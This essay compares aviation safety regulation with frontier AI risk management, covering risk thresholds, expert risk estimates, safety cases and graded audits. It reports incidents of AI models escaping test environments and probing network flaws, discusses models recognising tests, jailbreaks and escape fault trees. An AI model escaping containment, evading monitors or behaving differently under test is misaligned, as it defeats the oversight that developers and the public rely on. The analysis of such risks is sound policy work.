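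Another objection is that general-purpose models, like electricity, have countless effects that their makers can't foresee and shouldn't have to answer for. Regulators would therefore have to specify which harms count. They would also have to decide how much to value a human life or the interests of future generations, and people disagree about both. Koessler and her co-authors reply that companies already make these judgments implicitly whenever they release a model.

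They advise companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would first choose how much risk to accept, then work out how a model could cause harm, and then estimate the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. Day-to-day decisions would depend mostly on capability tests. A risk estimate above the limit could also lead to further tests or a report to the board or regulator, without automatically stopping a release.

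Using risk estimates to set capability thresholds is sensible, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty in the estimates. If an estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred, the threshold will be in the wrong place. The threshold can also look more certain than the estimate behind it, because a model either passes a test or fails it.

### What developers and regulators ask for now

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define the thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other measures, and most chose capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies. Two of the nine, xAI and Magic, relied heavily on benchmark scores, which are numerical but measure how many test tasks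 a model can do rather than how likely it is to harm anyone.

The thresholds differ considerably in wording. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the frameworks of three developers in July 2026. The table gives the lower threshold where a framework has more than one.

| Framework | Threshold for cyberattacks | Threshold for biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
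| Anthropic, versions 3.0 and 3.2 (2026) | None | Significant help to people with basic technical training |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Enough help to actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm on the same scale |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Removing bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats |

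Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold, since expected harm combines likelihood and severity, but it gives no figure for "severe". Anthropic conceded in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed its lower biological threshold. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute urged the company to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

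Such differences can affect what happens when a model is released. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed two out of ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. OpenAI judged that the model had reached the company's cyber threshold and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed six out of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the result triggered no requirements under it.

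Developers also increasingly assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that some developers use human performance or an earlier state of the world as the baseline, while others use their own previous model or a competitor's. The paper warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises without any single comparison revealing it. If each of ten releases is 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth is about 2.6 times as risky as the model before the first.

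A fixed baseline from before AI would avoid this problem, but it is becoming harder to establish. Attackers now use AI in ways that outsiders can't easily see, so researchers can confidently count fewer attacks as unaided. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) expect that researchers may eventually have to recruit people and compare their work with and without AI.

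The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more than most developers' frameworks contain. Developers of the most advanced models have to estimate systemic risks, decide in advance what is acceptable and include a safety margin. The margin should allow for later gains in ability, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that users evade. But the estimate doesn't have to be a number, and may be a probability distribution, a matrix or a word such as "moderate". The code also calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what they are.

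California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk by its severity: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. It sets no maximum probability for such an event. According to Anterola and colleagues, the law penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, not for missing a common standard. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation the FAA, rather than the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures.

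### A limit for a system that is mostly model

Aviation limits the risk of the whole aircraft without giving its software a failure rate, and a frontier AI developer could apparently do the same for a system that contains a model. But the limit is useful in aviation because engineers can measure how often much of the aircraft fails, including its pumps and generators. A frontier model can be most of the system as well as the part nobody can measure, so a limit may be less useful there.

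Suppose a developer runs a model as an agent on its own computers and wants the chance of a catastrophic escape to be below one in a million per year. In a simple fault tree, an escape requires the model to attempt it, a monitor to miss the attempt and the containment to fail. Engineers can estimate how often the monitor's servers will crash, but the risk depends more on how often the model will attempt an escape and whether the monitor, which may itself be an AI model, will recognise the attempt. If the developer followed aviation's practice and entered no probability for the models' mistakes, the calculation would cover little except broken hardware, and the system could meet the limit even if nobody had examined the main danger.

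The calculation therefore has to include the models' behaviour, but the operating record is too short to provide the probabilities. By the zero-failure rule, showing at 95% confidence that a system causes a catastrophe less than once in a million years takes about three million comparable system-years without one. With twenty frontier systems in use at any time, that would take 150,000 years. Four years without a catastrophe would give only 80 system-years, enough to support a rate below one in 27 per system-year. Across all twenty systems, that record would still be compatible with almost one catastrophe every sixteen months.

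Developers couldn't get enough operating experience by counting every copy of a model as a separate system. The copies have the same weights, so a method that defeats the safeguards of one will probably defeat those of the others, much as the same counter overflow could have shut down all four generator control units on a Boeing 787. Years of operation also have to be comparable to be added together, but developers often replace a model within months, and the new one may be able to do things that the old one couldn't. Bayesian methods could reduce the amount of experience needed, but only if developers already had good grounds for high confidence in the model's safety.

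Misuse creates a further problem because it has no stable operational profile. Sensor readings trigger faults in a pump program by chance, whereas attackers look for faults on purpose. Suppose a model refuses 9,999 of 10,000 harmful requests in a test. Someone then publishes the one wording that works, and soon most people with harmful intentions use it. The model hasn't changed, but its failure rate in use may have risen from 0.01% to nearly 100%.

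Success rates also depend on how many tokens (the small units of text that models process) an attacker uses. In the simulated network attacks, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A rate measured at one token budget may therefore be too low for an attacker with a larger budget.

### Estimates from risk models and experts

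Without a record of catastrophes, analysts can break a scenario into steps and estimate the probability of each, as nuclear engineers do. Classical versions of this method assume that analysts can identify most ways of failing in advance. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is a poor fit for general-purpose models in open-ended use. Cyberattacks are among the easier cases to estimate, because security specialists have catalogued the steps and have some data on past attacks.

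SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, began by estimating the probability of a single step in a cyberattack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which experts considered a criminal group trying to create and install malware in a large company. The experts were told that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. They estimated that it would succeed 30% to 35% of the time with the models of the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks. The experts disagreed widely, even though the panel was small and the researchers had already excluded two people who had misread the question.

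The organisation then built models of nine complete attack scenarios, which Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe. In each of them,

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is in turn the product of the chances of success at each step of the attack, given success in the earlier ones. Nine security experts estimated these quantities for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, at several levels of AI ability, then discussed and revised their answers. Each expert had to provide 50 estimates, and the exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model play five different experts.

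In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated harm. The two decreases, for espionage by top state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, are doubtful. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder the attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI. The narrower ranges left out unlikely but very high values, which lowered the average, so part of the apparent decrease came from how the estimates were made.

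When human and simulated experts judged the same scenario, their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if the numbers of attackers and attempts and the damage were each 70% lower, the expected harm would be 37 times lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates.

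It is also unclear how accurate the human panel was. One expert estimated a value with AI that was only a third of the value without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the value without AI. The estimates were also less certain for more capable AI, so they were least precise for the models that would matter most. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

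*Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes using simulated experts more widely, on the grounds that panels like those in nuclear risk studies are too slow and expensive for most purposes. That would make estimates cheaper, but if the simulated experts share a bias, consulting more of them won't remove it.

Anterola and colleagues used the same basic formula for cybercrime as a whole. They started from about $500 billion of harm a year without AI, and calculated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview could add $67.9 billion. The starting figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and that uncertainty alone puts the added harm between $14 billion and $136 billion. Most of the other inputs were their own assumptions. They gave no number for biological attacks because the evidence was too thin. Existing tests mostly cover finding and understanding information,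 and there are few accepted tests for later steps such as producing and spreading a weapon.

Forecasts of the worst outcomes vary even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts see a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe involving AI by 2030, and a 2% chance by 2050. It contrasts this with the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimates a 25% chance of human extinction in the next few decades. Extinction should be less likely than catastrophe in general, so the disagreement is larger than the difference between these figures.

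Even the experts' lower figures average almost one in a thousand per year, about 800 times a limit of one in a million. If twenty systems shared that risk equally, each system's share would still be about 40 times the limit. A regulator who trusted these forecasts and enforced such a limit would have to stop frontier AI development. There is no better number for a regulator who doesn't trust them.

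Some critics think nobody should give such figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. In response, Gold (2026) objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that no field has a record of predicting such events, so a stated probability implies expertise that doesn't exist. The institute has begun publishing forecasts by AI models, some of which approach the accuracy of the best human forecasters. But accuracy on questions that are soon settled is weak evidence of accuracy on catastrophes that have never happened.

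### What an uncertain number can do

Supporters of numerical limits reply that nuclear engineers also started with poor estimates. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post by SaferAI, describes the first large probabilistic study of reactor safety, which American regulators published in 1975. Critics attacked the estimates, and the regulators partly rejected the findings in 1979. But the engineers had written down their assumptions, so others could challenge them one by one. They also found that much of the risk came from apparently minor events rather than the dramatic failures that regulators worried about. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with such an event. Regulators later set a limit of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

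The comparison supports estimating risk more strongly than it supports setting binding limits. The engineers learned about minor events by tracing how accidents could develop, which they could have done without a limit on total risk. They could also count pump and valve failures, whereas SaferAI hasn't yet compared its risk models with real incidents.

In the discussion below the post, one reader argued that the models omit the most important effects, namely that attacks will become much more common if they become more profitable, and that companies will improve their defences if losses grow. The reader would rather ask experts directly about total damage, since a detailed model only hides their disagreement if they agree on each step but not on the total. SaferAI answered that narrow questions ensure everyone considers the same scenario, and that it hopes to try both methods and compare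 the results.

Insurance offers another precedent. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has long required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. This partly answers the objection that attackers make risk impossible to estimate. The exercise helps more with estimating severity than probability, since an insurer can work out what a given attack would cost without knowing how often to expect one.

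An uncertain estimate can settle a decision if it is far enough from the limit. Suppose a regulator allowed a model to add a billion dollars of cyber harm a year. (SB 53 uses the same amount, but for a single incident.) In the central estimate by Anterola and colleagues, public access would add almost 68 times that much. It would still add about $3.7 billion even if they used their lowest starting figure and assumed that better defences cancelled all the extra harm from phishing and other common attacks. The conclusion could change if the assumed effect of AI on more sophisticated attacks is wrong, but critics can see that assumption and test it.

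The same calculation isn't enough to decide whether a developer may offer the model only to approved customers. To meet the limit, identity checks and monitoring would have to reduce harmful use to about 1.5% of what public access would allow (0.7% to 7%, depending on the starting figure). Nobody has published the measurements needed to show that real safeguards achieve this, but auditors can at least use the estimate to decide what to measure.

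A published limit would also show how much risk a company is willing to accept. A developer that releases a model after judging its risks "moderate" has accepted some chance of disaster on behalf of people who had no say, and they can't tell whether that chance is one in a hundred or one in a million. If the developer had to state the figure, the public and regulators could object to it, even if nobody could yet verify that the model met it. Koessler and colleagues think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set the limit. Until risk estimates improve, a regulator could require developers to publish them with their ranges and assumptions, without treating a result below the limit as proof of safety.

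## Could assurance levels be written for frontier AI models?

Assurance levels require agreement on how much harm a fault could do and which checks that harm calls for, but they don't require a failure rate. Frontier AI developers already promise stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, and researchers outside the companies have proposed graded audits. None of these schemes is yet a counterpart of DO-178C. Anthropic's came closest, but the company has since moved away from that approach.

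### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy graded safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL). Under the October 2024 version, a model that reached certain capability thresholds needed safeguards that met the ASL-3 standard for security or for deployment. Anthropic (2026) still publishes the plans it made for ASL-3. The deployment plans had four layers: limits on access, classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring of the model's outputs, and a procedure for finding and closing jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The security plans covered 17 kinds of control, including fake model weights as bait for thieves and searches for surveillance equipment.

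This resembles a design assurance level, with ability in place of severity. But version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, no longer relies on such levels. Anthropic says it can't specify far in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It keeps the ASL-3 protections as a minimum for models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. For more dangerous abilities, it describes what a developer should argue and which measures the argument will probably need. For example, a developer whose model can automate AI research should make a strong argument that even its own chief executive couldn't use the model to cause a catastrophe.

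Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. DO-178C largely avoids this problem because every level A program has the same 71 objectives.

Anthropic's own staff assess the risks and write a report every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated officer approve it. If the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. An outside review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements, but the policy gives them no power to stop a release.

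A weak safety argument does not always stop a release. Anthropic no longer promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations regardless of what other developers do, because if a careful developer paused, less careful ones could set the pace. It commits to delay only in limited circumstances, such as when it clearly leads its competitors in building a model that can automate AI research. It can still choose to wait in other cases. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November 2026, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic can end this pause whenever it likes, whereas an aircraft maker needs the regulator's agreement to go ahead.

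### OpenAI's grades and stages

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two grades of dangerous ability, High and Critical. The company doesn't release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends the safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

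In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered its rules outdated and was rewriting them. In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release.

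A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes how OpenAI reviews both a model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) can yet prevent harm by itself. Employees then try the model on real work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. Before public release, outsiders also test the most capable models. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

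The company also wants developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody designed.

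### How much confidence a safety case can bear

A safety case can replace a fixed list of work only if someone can judge how convincing it is. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) tried to measure this for an inability argument, which is an argument that a model isn't capable enough to cause a particular harm, in this case by helping with cyberattacks. (The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has published a template for such arguments.) They found confidence hard to quantify, but trying to do so can improve the safety case by exposing its weak points.

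Part of the difficulty is that small doubts accumulate. Suppose an inability argument depends on ten claims, for example that the test tasks cover the main kinds of attack and that the testers got the best performance the model can give. An assessor is 95% confident in each claim, and the argument fails if any of them is wrong. If the doubts are independent, the assessor can be about 60% confident in the conclusion. If they aren't, that confidence could be as low as 50%, because in the worst case the ten 5% doubts add up. To guarantee 99% confidence in the conclusion, the assessor would need to be 99.9% confident in each claim, and few claims about a new model's abilities warrant that much confidence.

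Barrett and his co-authors used language models as a panel of simulated experts to estimate confidence in the most basic claims. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce but, as with SaferAI's simulated experts, not necessarily accurate.

Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company graded Critical for cyberattacks. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A safety case for such a model has to show that the safeguards will hold or that the model won't attempt the harm, and both are harder to test than whether the model can complete a task.

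Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a case of this harder kind. It argues through eight numbered claims that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. One claim is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". It rests on four lines of evidence, two of which make such misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Combining weaker grounds into a stronger conclusion is reasonable if they don't all fail for the same reason. But the report also lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones, which are two of the four lines of evidence, could both be weaker. Engineers have the same difficulty with separately written programs.

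### Grading the audit instead of the model

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of AI companies.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they may still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its normal interface, and some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
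| 2 | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of training records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All models, systems and decisions | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

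The January 2026 proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 2 was expected to become practical by the middle of that year, and levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest. The choice of level would depend on how much harm a mistaken audit could do and how strongly the company is tempted to cut corners, but the proposal doesn't set a rule for choosing.

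These audit levels describe how confident auditors are in their conclusion, whatever it is, whereas aviation's design assurance levels set the work a developer has to do. A company could therefore receive a level 3 finding that its safeguards are very poor. The public might still read "level 3" as a mark of safety, much as people have misread "SIL 4 software" as a failure rate.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one product can mislead. Auditors might test the main public model and miss a riskier one that employees use internally, or test a model before the company gives it a new tool. Even if the public service is well protected, thieves might have an easier way to steal the model's weights and run the model without any of the company's safeguards.

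### A model has no single function

In aviation, the assurance level depends on the function, but a general-purpose model has no single function to classify. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most risk management standards for AI assume narrower systems and start from a system's intended purpose. Developers would also have to classify foreseeable misuse, but most organisations don't list it systematically.

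A regulator could grade each model by its worst plausible use. Almost every frontier model would then need the strictest level, and the grade would not help anyone decide where to put the most effort.

Grading models by ability, as OpenAI does, has a related weakness. Aviation's scale can stop at the loss of the aircraft, but models can keep improving after they reach the top grade. A successor to Astra that was ten times better at finding security flaws would still be graded Critical.

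Grading each use separately is more promising. OpenAI's three stages are a step towards this, since the safeguards change with what the model can reach. A hospital could then demand more evidence for a model used to prescribe drugs than for one used to draft letters. But the same weights serve both purposes, and if someone steals them, the restrictions on use no longer apply.

### Which checks work, and for how long

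Aviation has used checks like those in DO-178C for decades, while frontier developers have a much shorter record to draw on. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported in October that the company had reached the goal early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran between April and September. The comparison is useful evidence of the two searches' relative strength, but it doesn't show how many jailbreaks both missed, and Anthropic judged the result itself.

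Incidents are beginning to provide another kind of record. After the July breach, OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain its most capable models. On 20 September, an agent in training found a flaw in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

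A standards committee could already turn such experience into objectives. These could require that training have no route to the internet, that an independent team try to break out of the isolated environment, and that operators be able to halt every job within a minute. An auditor can test all of these without understanding what the model has learned. No comparable test shows that a model lacks hidden goals, so the first useful levels would probably cover containment and monitoring. They would help most during research, because a released model has to work outside the isolated environment, where developers depend more on its alignment.

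Any such standard would need frequent revision. DO-178C dates from 2011, while Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, four of them in the five months after the rewrite of February 2026. Many of the changes make the policy clearer, but a developer that writes its own rules can also relax them, while an aircraft maker that misses an objective can't rewrite DO-178C. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, perhaps with good reason, explaining that this would avoid rushed and poorer tests.

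Audits have the same problem with time, because a level 2 audit lasts for months and the company may replace the model before it ends. Brundage and colleagues warn that some findings could become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions no longer holds. Auditors would monitor the model's behaviour continuously, review each major release or serious incident, and examine slow-changing matters such as management at long intervals.

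### Who would check

Outside assessors mostly work at AI companies' invitation. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work inside the company to assess the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, but it is a pilot that OpenAI set up.

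Both companies have also asked for legal requirements. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. The power to block training would be something like the FAA's power to refuse a certificate. OpenAI supports mandatory national rules and two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Standards for auditors would be important because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body that supervises auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. They also want someone other than the audited company to pay for audits from level 3 upwards.

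### Would the levels certify paperwork?

Sceptics can argue that assurance levels would mainly produce documents, and can point to Windows 2000, which passed a security evaluation despite its flaws. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Anthropic already commissions an outside review of its policy about once a year, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe, so a developer could pass such a review with a well-documented decision to release a dangerous model.

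Supporters can reply that auditors at the higher levels would do much more than read documents. At level 2 they would repeat a sample of the company's own tests, check that the model they examined is the one the public uses, and interview staff to learn whether decisions follow the written policy. The objection is much stronger against level 1, where auditors largely accept what the company tells them, and Brundage and colleagues considered only level 1 achievable when they wrote.

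OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra also counts against the sceptics, since a review that was only a formality would hardly have stopped a model so close to release. But OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether the model met it. Without an outside checker, the public can't tell how far that model fell short, or how narrowly the models OpenAI released had passed.
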